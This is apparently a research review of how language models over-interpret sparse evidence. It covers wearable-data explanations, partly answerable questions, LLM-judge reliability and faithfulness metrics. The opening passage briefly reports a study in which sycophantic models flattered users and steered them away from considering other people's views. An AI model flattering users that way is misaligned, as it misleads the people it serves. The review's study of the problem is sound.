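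The grader looked for flattery, so it would probably have passed a confident reading that the user did not want to hear. A flattering answer can even contain less speculation about other people. A model can tell a user that they did nothing wrong without claiming anything about why their sister was angry. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, in conversations about personal conflicts, a sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic one did and was much less likely to encourage the user to consider that person's point of view.

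A direct test would give models the same ambiguous episode from a user who hopes for a friendly explanation, one who suspects an unfriendly one and one who has no preference. If flattery were the whole cause, the user with no preference should get an answer that favours neither explanation. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Fong and colleagues ran this test. The outsiders in Yuan and colleagues' prompts come closest to the user with no preference, and in 30 of the 36 answers to them the models still favoured one reading, though they worded it cautiously.

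## Explaining a bad day from phone and sleep records

People who sleep badly or move less than usual often don't know why, and they can now ask a language model to work it out from the data on their phone or watch. *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one such service, which OpenAI offers for interpreting fitness-tracker data. The data can show that someone slept less than usual, but they seldom show the cause.

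Zhu and colleagues audited explanations of this kind in May 2026. They selected 829 bad days from the lives of American college students and had three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explain each day at three levels of evidence and under two prompts, which produced 14,922 explanations. Between levels, they kept the event fixed and changed only how much of the record a model could see. This avoids a weakness of the research on course documents, where the sparse and detailed documents described different courses.

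### The students and their bad days

The days come from three datasets in which students let an app on their phones record their behaviour and regularly reported their mood. StudentLife covers one ten-week term at Dartmouth College. CollegeExperience covers a later group at Dartmouth from 2017 to 2022. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers students at one American university for ten weeks in each of four years, and these students also wore Fitbits that measured their steps and sleep.

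At the first level of evidence, a model sees only activity, sleep and any mood reports. Each further level keeps everything from the level below and adds to it:

| Dataset | Students | Days | Second level adds | Third level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 45 | 229 | Conversation, phone use, ambient light | The student's calendar, classes and deadlines |
| GLOBEM | 237 | 300 | Calls, screen time, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi | Location, the university's calendar |
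| CollegeExperience | 150 | 300 | Conversation, calls, phone unlocks, app use | Location, the university's calendar |

A bad day is one on which a student's activity, sleep or mood falls well below that student's own recent level. Zhu and colleagues measure the drop with a z-score:

z = (value on the day − student's recent average) / standard deviation of the student's recent values

A day counts as anomalous if its z-score is −1 or lower. For a student who sleeps 7.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, a night of 6.5 hours meets that threshold.

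This threshold is low. If a student's values follow a normal distribution, about 16% of days will meet it, or roughly one a week. Many of the 829 days may therefore reflect ordinary variation, with no particular cause for a model to find.

### Two prompts that ask for a cause

Both prompts contain the student's baseline, the data for the three days ending with the bad one, a summary of what is missing, and a request to explain what may have contributed to the bad day.

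The first prompt, which Zhu and colleagues call "open", is more restrictive than the question most people would type. It includes instructions to be honest about uncertainty, separate observations from interpretations where possible, flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. The scores under this prompt may therefore understate how often the same models over-interpret when somebody just asks, "Why did I sleep so badly?"

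The "bounded" prompt adds a strict grounding instruction. The model must use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that it cannot trace to the data, treat blank values as missing, hedge when evidence is weak, separate observations from interpretations and respect the order of events. One of the detailed rules forbids saying that X caused Y "unless both X and Y are observed in the data". A model could take this as permission to blame a quiet day on a short night just because the record contains both.

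### Sixteen ways to go too far

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the LLM judge. For every explanation it answered 16 yes-or-no questions, each about one form of epistemic overreach. The score is the share of questions with the answer yes:

overreach score = items marked yes / 16

In an invented example, a student's record shows five hours of sleep, compared with an average of seven and a half, along with normal activity and no mood report. A model writes, "You slept five hours, well below your usual seven and a half. You were clearly stressed about your coursework, and worrying about it kept you awake."

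| Item | Overreach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported cause | Yes | Nothing in the record points to stress. |
| Association treated as cause | No | The explanation doesn't blame anything that the record contains. |
| Speculative mechanism | Yes | The record can't show that worrying kept the student awake. |
| Unacknowledged missing evidence | Yes | The explanation ignores the missing mood report. |
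| Missing evidence treated as normal | No | It doesn't take the missing report as a sign that all was well. |
| Unobserved context | Yes | The record says nothing about coursework. |
| Overstated certainty | Yes | "Clearly" presents a guess as established. |
| Insufficient hedging | Yes | The claim about stress has no "may" or "might". |
| Overgeneralised conclusion | No | The claims concern one night. |
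| Events in the wrong order; evidence moved to the wrong time; a later event blamed for an earlier one; cause and effect that don't fit the timeline | No (all four) | The supposed stress comes before the short night. |
| Inferred condition | No | The explanation names no illness or disorder. |
| Inferred psychological state | Yes | Stress is a state of mind that the student never reported. |
| Clinical escalation | No | It doesn't treat the night as a warning sign. |

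Seven of the 16 items are marked yes, for a score of 0.438. Three of the real GPT-5-nano explanations that Zhu and colleagues print as examples got the same score.

Suppose the model had written that the student may have been stressed about coursework and that worry might have kept them awake, and had also noted that the mood report was missing. This version would have three fewer marks, and the score would fall to 0.25. The other four marks would remain because the record contains nothing about stress or coursework, however tentatively the model suggests them.

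Epistemic overreach is thus somewhat broader than over-interpretation. A model that lists stress, a noisy neighbour and a faulty sensor as possibilities doesn't state that any of them is true or likely, but the judge could still mark each as an unsupported cause. Zhu and colleagues intend this, because they think even "may suggest stress" goes too far when the record contains no evidence of stress.

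One idea, such as stress about coursework, can add several marks to the score, and an explanation that lists five unsupported causes may get no more marks than an explanation with one. The rubric does not penalise under-interpretation, so a model that only repeats the numbers gets zero, the best possible score.

### Unsupported causes and inferred states of mind

The 16 items belong to five dimensions: causes, missing context, confidence, timing and diagnosis. The last covers conditions and psychological states as well as alarm about a student's health. Under the open prompt, the judge marked the following shares of the items in each dimension:

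| Dimension | Share of items marked |
|---|---|
| Causes | 39.4% in StudentLife, 29.5% in GLOBEM, 32.5% in CollegeExperience |
| Confidence | 23.2% to 26.3% |
| Diagnosis | 16.7% to 22.0% |
| Missing context | 1.7% to 3.5% |
| Timing | Almost none |

Items about causes make up 40% to 44% of all the marks. In StudentLife, 39.4% of the causal items were marked. Each explanation has three of these items, so at least 39.4% of the explanations contained a causal overreach, and the true share is higher unless every explanation with a marked causal item had all three marked.

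The models usually got the facts of the day right, including the drop and the order of events, and then added a reason, such as stress, fatigue, a disrupted routine or social withdrawal. In one StudentLife case, a student's mood score fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. The scores are direct evidence that the student felt worse, but they don't show why. GPT-5-nano still gave causes, with more confidence than the judge thought the record justified.

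Inferring a state of mind from behaviour is riskier still, because the link between them is weak even in data covering much longer periods. Of the features Xu and colleagues tested in GLOBEM, sleep over the past two weeks and unlocking the phone at night correlated most strongly with depression scores, yet they describe these correlations only as above 0.1. In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a week of CollegeExperience data to forecast which of four levels of mental-health symptoms a student would report about a week later. Their best general model, trained for the task, reached an average F1 of 0.58. Forecasting is harder than judging the present, but a model that concludes from three days of records that a student felt overwhelmed has much less evidence.

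Accuracy improved a great deal when Feng and colleagues let some of their models learn about each student individually. Part of the gain may come from learning how each student usually feels. That is useful for a forecast, but it is a prior about the person and not evidence about a particular day.

Some of the bad days may be errors in the data. One poor night's sleep in GLOBEM is recorded as 25.67 hours, with a z-score of −2.03. Nobody sleeps for more than 24 hours in a day, and a negative z-score should mean less sleep than usual, which suggests that the record is wrong. GPT-5-nano noted that the value was anomalous but moved on to possible causes, and scored 0.375.

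### More evidence, similar scores

The table gives the average score at each level of evidence, first under the open prompt and then under the bounded one. The last column gives the average difference in score between the two prompts when the same model explained the same day from the same evidence.

| Dataset and model | First level | Second level | Third level | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
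| StudentLife: Llama | 0.123 → 0.059 | 0.117 → 0.072 | 0.123 → 0.067 | −0.055 |
| StudentLife: Qwen | 0.175 → 0.156 | 0.175 → 0.149 | 0.159 → 0.139 | −0.022 |
| StudentLife: GPT | 0.211 → 0.070 | 0.208 → 0.082 | 0.223 → 0.088 | −0.134 |
| GLOBEM: Llama | 0.123 → 0.063 | 0.023 → 0.038 | 0.016 → 0.025 | −0.012 |
| GLOBEM: Qwen | 0.177 → 0.148 | 0.143 → 0.128 | 0.144 → 0.106 | −0.028 |
| GLOBEM: GPT | 0.193 → 0.064 | 0.213 → 0.087 | 0.215 → 0.089 | −0.127 |
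| CollegeExperience: Llama | 0.131 → 0.069 | 0.123 → 0.084 | 0.016 → 0.026 | −0.030 |
| CollegeExperience: Qwen | 0.169 → 0.132 | 0.151 → 0.160 | 0.090 → 0.093 | −0.009 |
| CollegeExperience: GPT | 0.194 → 0.074 | 0.207 → 0.082 | 0.200 → 0.089 | −0.118 |

Richer evidence did not reliably lower the score. Averaged over the three models, open-prompt scores stayed flat in StudentLife (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168). They fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but Llama accounted for about 90% of the fall in GLOBEM and 60% in CollegeExperience.

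Llama's scores drop sharply after a single step up in evidence, from 0.123 to 0.023 in GLOBEM and from 0.123 to 0.016 in CollegeExperience. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as the more conservative model, which more often stays close to the record. The amount of data may also have overwhelmed it. One of its printed explanations, which scored zero, lists the day's values and notes that sleep was below the baseline. A small model given a long block of data might only list values or fail to produce an explanation, and the rubric would reward either result.

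*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that this model struggles with such data. It tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about real people's health records. Llama-3.2-3B answered 19.6% correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing and 72.9% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5-nano better shows how extra evidence affects a model that keeps offering explanations. Its open-prompt score was slightly higher at the third level of evidence than at the first in all three datasets. Under the bounded prompt, its score rose with each level in every dataset. The increases are small, at most 0.025 from the first level to the third, or less than half an item. Zhu and colleagues tested for significant differences between prompts, not between levels of evidence, so some of the increases may be due to chance. Still, they all count against the idea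 that more data makes this model more careful. Qwen's open-prompt scores did fall, most clearly in CollegeExperience.

Zhu and colleagues attribute StudentLife's higher overall scores to its personal detail, which gives a model more material for a plausible story. There is limited support for this in the results. Scores on the three datasets start out almost equal when models see only the core record, and adding students' own classes and deadlines barely changes the StudentLife average. Most of the gap arises because Llama's scores then drop sharply on the other two datasets.

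The evidence added in the experiment, such as Bluetooth scans and unlock counts, gives more detail about what a student did but rarely shows why. A university's calendar may show that it was exam week without showing that this student had an exam. The third level's input is therefore longer but still contains fairly little that helps answer the question. A diary entry reading "party upstairs until four" would be much more directly relevant, and the audit doesn't show what the models would have done with it.

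### The bounded prompt

The bounded prompt lowered the average score from 0.168 to 0.098 in StudentLife, from 0.139 to 0.083 in GLOBEM and from 0.142 to 0.090 in CollegeExperience. In each dataset, this meant roughly one fewer form of overreach per explanation, but between one and two remained.

Most of the improvement came from GPT-5-nano, whose scores fell by about 60%. It had the highest scores in every dataset with the open prompt, then dropped well below Qwen. Qwen's scores fell by 13% in StudentLife, 18% in GLOBEM and only 6% in CollegeExperience. All nine paired differences are statistically significant in Zhu and colleagues' tests. However, the tests treat each pair of explanations as independent, even though the same day appears at three levels and many students contribute several days. Qwen's small improvement in CollegeExperience might not be significant in a stricter test.

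In a few cases the bounded prompt raised the score. Llama's score at the second level in GLOBEM rose from 0.023 to 0.038, a 64% increase, or about one extra mark for every four explanations. If Llama was mostly listing values there, the explicit request for interpretations in the bounded prompt may have led it to add some.

The instruction worked in one of the printed examples but only partly in another. Both concern StudentLife students who had hardly moved and had apparently slept far longer than usual. GPT-5-nano described the low activity and long sleep, compared them with the days before and assigned no cause, so it scored zero. Llama began by writing that it could not determine the reason conclusively, but then suggested possible reasons anyway. The judge marked five items in its answer, including an inferred condition.

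The bounded prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence. This is surprising, since the prompt includes an instruction to hedge and phrases for doing so. Perhaps leaving out a cause is easier for a model than stating the remaining claims with the right confidence.

### How good is the measurement?

Two of the researchers independently marked 100 explanations to check that people could apply the rubric. They agreed in 75% of cases on whether an explanation contained any overreach. If both found overreach equally often, their chance-corrected agreement is at most 0.5. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half items. This difference is larger than the average effect of the bounded prompt.

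Disagreements of that size matter less when thousands of scores are averaged, provided they don't lean in one direction. The two raters also tended to rank explanations similarly, with a correlation of 0.817. They agreed on 86.3% of single items, but the judge marked only about one item in eight, and two people marking items at random at that rate would agree on 78%.

A more serious gap is that Zhu and colleagues give no figure for how well the LLM judge, which produced every score in the results, agreed with the two people. These figures only compare the two people with each other.

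The file given to the judge also had a column naming the prompt behind each explanation, so the judge may have scored answers written under strict instructions more leniently or more harshly than the rest. GPT-5-nano's improvement is probably too large for this bias alone to explain, but Qwen's is small enough that it could. Running the judge again with the column hidden would be an easy way to find out.

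The judge may have been too strict in another respect, because its instructions forbid it to use common sense to justify an explanation. One inactive student's phone recorded nearly 14 hours of sleep, and most readers would accept that this left less time for walking. They might also wonder whether the student had left the phone on a desk all day. Both suggestions rely on ordinary knowledge that the judge had to set aside, so it may have marked some supported inferences as unsupported.

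The question in both prompts presupposes an answer, as "What is Mara feeling?" does. People ask for explanations this way, so the scores are informative about how the models might behave in use. They are less informative about whether the models could recognise the limits of the evidence if asked directly.

### Stronger models and real users

None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and the audit can't show how much better the strongest would do. They are certainly better at reading the data. In WearableQA, Lee and colleagues asked models how strongly two measurements were associated in one person's record. A model can guess the answer from prior knowledge when the two go together almost by definition, such as steps and energy burned, but it has to read the data for pairs such as resting heart rate and stress. GPT-5.4 was right on 63.2% of the guessable pairs and only 15.0%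 of the others, although the associations were equally strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2% and 94.2%, so it hardly needed to rely on prior knowledge.

Reading a record correctly is not enough, however, because the models in the audit tended to describe the bad day accurately before they over-interpreted it. A further study suggests that recognising an unanswerable question is a separate difficulty. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that models given a raw wearable record refused only 48% of the out-of-scope questions in an existing test set. If they answered the rest, they made unsupported claims in response to 52% of the out-of-scope questions.

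*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes only one case, but it involves a commercial product and a decade of data. In January 2026, a newspaper columnist asked ChatGPT Health for a simple grade for heart health and got an F. The columnist's doctor disagreed, and considered the risk of a heart attack so low that an insurer would probably not pay for further tests. ChatGPT had relied on the watch's rough estimate of fitness. It had also treated swings in resting heart rate as evidence about the columnist's health, although they coincided with the purchase of new watches.

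ChatGPT suggested that medical records would make the grade more useful, and the grade rose to a D after they were connected. The records may not explain the rise, because the grade also moved between F and B when the columnist repeated the question with no new data. OpenAI said it could not reproduce swings that wide.

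## Questions that the supplied material only partly answers

The documents that an AI assistant answers from may cover only part of a question. For example, a student may ask an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score a course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the documents cover only the degree and the test.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study, run in November, of questions that the supplied material only partly answers. Mohammadi scored each part of an answer separately, whereas most earlier evaluations gave the whole answer one score. The pilot has five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. Each question comes with six versions of the reference material. Three versions cover a single part, and the others cover the first two parts, the first and last,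 or all three. This makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every case five times under each of two prompts. Mohammadi repeated the questions because single answers had been unreliable, even at temperature zero, the least random setting. In earlier runs, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later.

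### The health surcharge

In one case, the user asks whether they must pay Britain's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether their family is covered. The reference material states that the surcharge is payable and that dependants have the same entitlement to the National Health Service (NHS) as the main visa holder. It does not state what the payment covers, so it does not support the easy inference that healthcare will be free for the whole family.

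That conclusion is also too broad. According to the British government's guidance, *Pay for UK healthcare as part of your immigration application*, people who have paid can use the NHS free of charge once their visa starts, but still pay for prescriptions, dental treatment and eye tests. Mohammadi tried to build a similar trap into every incomplete version, so the models may have made more unsupported claims than they would on ordinary questions.

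An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 again, gave each part a verdict. Here is how the rules apply to an invented answer:

| Part of the question | Covered? | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must we pay the surcharge? | Yes | "Yes, as part of your online application." | Answered, with an added claim |
| Is healthcare then free? | No | "Yes, for all of you." | Unsupported claim |
| Is my family covered? | Yes | "They have the same NHS entitlement as you." | Correct answer |

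The detail about the online application is true, but it comes from the government's guidance, not the facts supplied in this example. Mohammadi still counts such additions. Hedged additions count too, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on your visa" would be a claim. When the facts don't cover part of a question, the model can abstain by saying it doesn't know, referring the user elsewhere or leaving that part out.

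### One added instruction

The basic prompt told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that reference material followed. The second prompt added a grounding instruction, which Mohammadi describes as one sentence, although it is two. The first sentence tells the model to "answer only from the reference material above", and the second tells it to "say so for that part" if the material leaves something out.

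| Verdict | Haiku, basic prompt | Haiku, grounded | Llama, basic prompt | Llama, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Added claim on a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Refusal, as a share of all parts | 1% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

Under the basic prompt, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 140 of 196 uncovered parts and Llama on 161 of 178. The totals are below 200 because Mohammadi excludes parts that a model refused to answer on safety or policy grounds. If refusals counted as abstentions, Llama's rate of unsupported claims would fall from about 90% to about 80%, so a model that refused more would look more careful.

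Haiku's rate also varied by subject, and was 40% for questions about the rights of a visa holder's family and 97% for questions about automating job applications. These differences are only suggestive, because each subject had about 40 uncovered parts, drawn from only five incomplete versions of the material.

The large effect of the instruction shows that both models could usually identify what the material left out. The basic prompt did not forbid outside knowledge, and many users would want an assistant to use it to fill the gaps. But a user who assumes that the whole answer comes from the documents cannot tell which sentences the model added.

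The instruction removed about 150 unsupported claims from Llama's answers, but Llama also failed to answer roughly 15 more parts that the material covered. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer about immigration is much worse than no answer. The instruction both restricted the model to the material and explicitly permitted it to abstain. The pilot never tested these separately, so it can't show which one produced the effect.

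### When "most" becomes "all"

With the grounding instruction, the models rarely introduced new facts. Most of their remaining errors overstated the material. For example, they changed "Most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". When asked whether bots are allowed, they turned "Many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". They also turned a requirement for a lawful basis, "such as consent or a contract", into a requirement for explicit consent.

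If the material says that most programmes require a score of 6.5, the answer "Every programme requires 6.5" is an over-interpretation, even though it adds no new topic or number. The answer is compatible with the material but not supported by it. It looks well grounded because the figure of 6.5 is in the material, but a student with a score of 6.0 might give up on a programme that would have accepted that score.

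Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found the same tendency in a task that should have given models no reason to add anything. They asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4-mini to compare how certain each original and its new version sounded. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 19.9% of them and lowered that of about 9%. When it rewrote scientific findings as news, the figures were 49.6% and about 25%. Llama 3.3 70B, however, lowered the certainty of radiology findings more often than it raised it.

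The experiment also helps to explain why models still strengthen wording when given a grounding instruction. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning and not to hallucinate, the models changed the certainty of fewer sentences, but they were still 1.4 times as likely to raise it as to lower it when paraphrasing scientific findings. Only an explicit instruction to preserve certainty balanced the increases and decreases. Mohammadi's instruction covered where an answer should come from but didn't address how firmly the model should state it.

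Belem and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's beliefs and its changes in certainty, which suggests that models don't strengthen claims because they already believe them. In the pilot, the form of the questions may matter more than the model's beliefs, since "is this allowed?" prompts a yes or a no.

### Hand labels

Mohammadi checked the judge by labelling three samples of ten answers, or 30 parts each, without seeing its verdicts. The measure of chance-corrected agreement was Cohen's kappa:

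kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Sample | Judge | Parts agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: no category for added claims | Haiku | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| Second: category introduced | Haiku | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| Third: rules for borderline cases introduced | Haiku | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| Third: same answers | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

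Both disagreements in the first sample were over answers that included an extra claim, which the rules did not yet cover. Mohammadi therefore added the category "answered, with an added claim", and agreement fell sharply. The new category doesn't explain the whole fall, because four of the twelve disagreements in the second sample were Mohammadi's own mistakes about refusals. In three others, the judge had clearly missed an added claim, and another four were borderline cases of advice, emphasis or strengthened wording.

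Under the new rules for borderline cases, advice counts as a claim only if it includes a fact, a faithful paraphrase does not count, and dropping a qualifier such as "most" does. Mohammadi and the Haiku judge still disagreed on ten parts of the third sample, mostly because Mohammadi saw an added claim where the judge did not. After rereading the ten, Mohammadi sided with the judge on five, with the original hand label on three and with neither on two. The hand labels are therefore not a reliable standard for this category either.

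Other researchers have had similar trouble with this boundary. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a person and an LLM judge labelled statements that models had made about cities after reading a supplied brief. In 88 cases, the person labelled a statement as an inference from the brief, while the judge labelled it as recalled from general knowledge. One such statement was that convenience stores sell little fresh produce. Agreement (kappa) rose from about 0.69 to 0.74 when the researchers merged the four labels into "acceptable" and "error".

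A judge who already knows a fact can also fail to notice that the text leaves it out. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, examined 2,044 sentences from summaries and found that about 9% could be confirmed only with outside knowledge. One document mentioned that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket, and a summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would accept this because the winner receives a green jacket, but the document doesn't explain that. LLM judges mostly classified such sentences as supported, so they are poor at catching true additions, which Mohammadi's rules count as errors.

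### A different judge, a different result

Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, judge all the same answers again:

| Answers | Added claims, Haiku as judge | Added claims, Sonnet as judge | Unsupported claims, Haiku as judge | Unsupported claims, Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, basic prompt | 25% | 56% | 71% | 85% |
| Llama, basic prompt | 26% | 41% | 90% | 93% |
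| Haiku, grounded | 2% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama, grounded | 8% | 19% | 6% | 9% |

The grounding instruction had a large effect whichever model judged the answers. The comparison between Haiku and Llama depended much more on the judge. Under the basic prompt, the Haiku judge accepted 54% of Haiku's parts and 44% of Llama's, a difference slightly too large to attribute to chance. The Sonnet judge accepted 30% of Haiku's and 32% of Llama's.

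Sonnet found more added claims in both models' answers than the Haiku judge did, so the Haiku judge was probably too lenient in general. The increase was larger for Haiku's answers, which could mean that Haiku had favoured its own writing. But Haiku may also make more of the subtle additions that only Sonnet caught. We can't tell whether 25% or 56% is closer to the truth, because the only hand labels made under the final rules are for answers to the grounded prompt.

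Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, warn that a new judge may be more capable or may just have different biases. Asking one judge several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, one small judge was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five.

A judge's record on other tasks is not a safe guide either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 15th on one and 6th on another. All three benchmarks ask which of two answers is better, which is a different skill from noticing that the word "most" has been left out.

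### How abstaining can lower a faithfulness score

Researchers often measure how well an answer stays within supplied material with Ragas, a tool introduced by Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*. A language model splits the answer into short statements, then decides whether the material supports each one:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

Suppose an assistant correctly answers the two covered parts of the surcharge question and adds, "I don't have information on whether healthcare is free." If Ragas treats each part as one statement and counts the last as unsupported, the score is 2/3. Replacing that sentence with "healthcare is free for all of you" also gives 2/3, so the score doesn't distinguish abstention from over-interpretation.

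Mohammadi found that Ragas did count such sentences as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic based on supplied figures. Of 20 hand-labelled answers, 15 contained an unsupported or added claim, but Ragas scored all 20 below 1. Treating any score below 1 as a sign of an unsupported claim therefore flagged every answer and was correct for only 15. The pilot's own judge agreed with Mohammadi on 19 of the 20.

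Ragas can still be a good tool for the task it was designed for. Es and colleagues tested it on 50 questions that a supplied Wikipedia passage fully answered, so abstaining was never the right response. Ragas compared an answer written with the passage to one written without it, and its choice of the more faithful answer matched people's 95% of the time.

*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of document-based conversations, deals with the problem by first checking whether an answer means "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, such an answer gets full marks and any other answer gets zero. But answers to partly answerable questions still get an ordinary faithfulness score unless the model abstains completely, so this check doesn't solve the problem for the questions in Mohammadi's pilot.

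### From facts to feelings

The pilot's results need to be replicated even for factual questions. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and all the hand labels. The pilot tested only two models, neither among the strongest of 2026, and both judges came from Anthropic. Haiku also did so well with the grounding instruction that these 30 cases would probably not distinguish between stronger models.

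Unsupported claims nearly disappeared in Mohammadi's study, but that result is the least likely to carry over to moods and emotions. Mohammadi could decide in advance which parts the material covered, which is harder to do for a mood. A model may decide that Mara's look out of the window covers her mood, and so call her sad while following the instruction as it understands it. In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, an even stricter instruction reduced overreach but did not eliminate it.

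Models probably strengthen claims about emotions too, since they can drop the "may" from "she may be sad" as easily as the "most" from a test requirement. The models that Fong and colleagues tested became firmer in their claims about a friend's motives without new evidence. Scoring these changes would be harder than in the pilot, because nobody could look up the right answer.

People also find it hard to agree on whether a text supports a feeling. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), models summarised amateur short stories. In one story, the narrator visits their mother's grave and hears her voice calling them a brat. All three models that summarised it described the encounter as pleasant or comforting. Subbiah and colleagues count this as an error because the mother had been cruel. But the narrator also laughs, smiles and remarks that the mother can no longer hurt anyone,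 so a reader could argue that the narrator feels relief, if not comfort. Three of the researchers judged whether each summary in the study was faithful to its story, and at first all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

A strict rule would make such judgements more consistent, but it would also reject some supported inferences. The judge in *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), a benchmark for describing speakers' feelings, is not allowed to treat an emotion as implied unless the text it is checking against states it explicitly. Applied to stories, that rule would correctly reject the claim that Mara is sad, but it would also reject the claim that the woman in the nursing-home story is sad, which her story supports.

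## Why missing detail can produce more unsupported inference

A model can make more unsupported claims about a sparse input without treating any single question less carefully. Let c be the coverage, u the unsupported-claim rate, and a the share of answerable questions on which the model adds an unsupported claim to its answer. The share of all questions that attract an unsupported claim is then:

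overall rate = (1 − c)u + ca

Mohammadi's pilot provides values for u and a. The table shows the overall rates these values imply for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a in the top row and u in the bottom row. The last two columns use verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stricter judge.

| Coverage | Basic prompt | Grounded | Basic prompt, stricter judge | Grounded, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25% | 2% | 56% | 17% |
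| Two thirds | 40% | 1% | 66% | 12% |
| One third | 56% | 1% | 75% | 7% |
| None | 71% | 0% | 85% | 2% |

Under the basic prompt, the rate rises as coverage falls because u is larger than a. With the grounding instruction, the rate drops as coverage falls, because most of the remaining errors are additions to the answers to answerable questions, and a sparse input can answer fewer questions.

The table assumes that u and a stay constant as coverage changes, but the pilot gives reasons to doubt this. Haiku's u ranged from 0.40 to 0.97 depending on the subject, which would move the overall rate at one-third coverage from 35% to 73%. Every version of the reference material covered at least one part of the question, so the table's bottom row is an extrapolation.

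The arithmetic doesn't explain why models answer so many questions that the input leaves open, or whether they do so more often when the input has less detail.

### Falling back on the prior

When an input doesn't settle a question, a model can still answer from its prior. Suppose a model expects characters in quiet domestic scenes to be sad 50% of the time, bored 30% and curious 20%. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each mood once the model has read a passage:

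P(mood | passage) = P(mood) × P(passage | mood) / P(passage)

If sad, bored and curious characters are equally likely to put down a cup and look out of a window, the sentence about Mara does not change the probability of each mood. If the text adds that she held out a hand to feel for rain, which a curious character would do 60% of the time and a sad or bored one 10%, the probability that she is curious rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 60%.

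| Mood | Prior | After the original sentence | After the detail about rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Bored | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Curious | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Without the detail about rain, the model's best guess is "sad". If it always states its best guess, it will call all of 100 such characters sad, although it estimates that only 50 are. The detail gives the model something other than the prior to base its answer on, but doesn't make it more careful.

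The random-premise test from McKenna and colleagues can detect this kind of fallback on factual questions. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) found something similar when models were asked to list names that met several conditions. The models often chose a famous name that failed one of them. When asked for Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, GPT-4o named Magellan and said in the same answer that he was born in Portugal.

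For emotions, the nearest evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) studied how seven small open-weight models choose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. They used sparse autoencoders to split this activity into features that each tend to correspond to one concept, then switched features off to see which affected the answer. Fear depended on a few strong features. The features for disgust were weaker and tended to be active along with those for anger (a correlation of 0.48), so the models often chose anger instead. The paper also cites earlier work in which models predicted anger and fear too often.

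This shows that models favour some emotions over others when a text expresses one. People who reported feeling one of the six emotions wrote all the texts, so the experiment didn't test whether the same preference determines the models' answers when a text expresses no emotion. Running it on emotionless texts would show which emotion each model chooses by default.

### Questions that assume an answer

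The prompt in that experiment ended with "the emotion implied is:", wording that presupposes the text implies one. Hao and colleagues tested a cruder version of the problem, in which a request refers to material that isn't there and the model should point out that it is missing. In one task, a model had to judge how well a response answered a query about an article, but the researchers had removed the query, the response or the article. In two other tasks, the model had to relate or summarise three articles but received only two.

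Seven models from 2024 gave perfect responses to between 4% and 29% of these requests. When the query was missing, some models changed the task and judged how well the response summarised the article. Others invented the missing article, and sometimes admitted it was hypothetical before analysing it anyway. A response could also lose marks for other reasons, so the scores do not measure how often models invented something. Every request presupposed the missing material, so we cannot tell how much the presupposition contributed.

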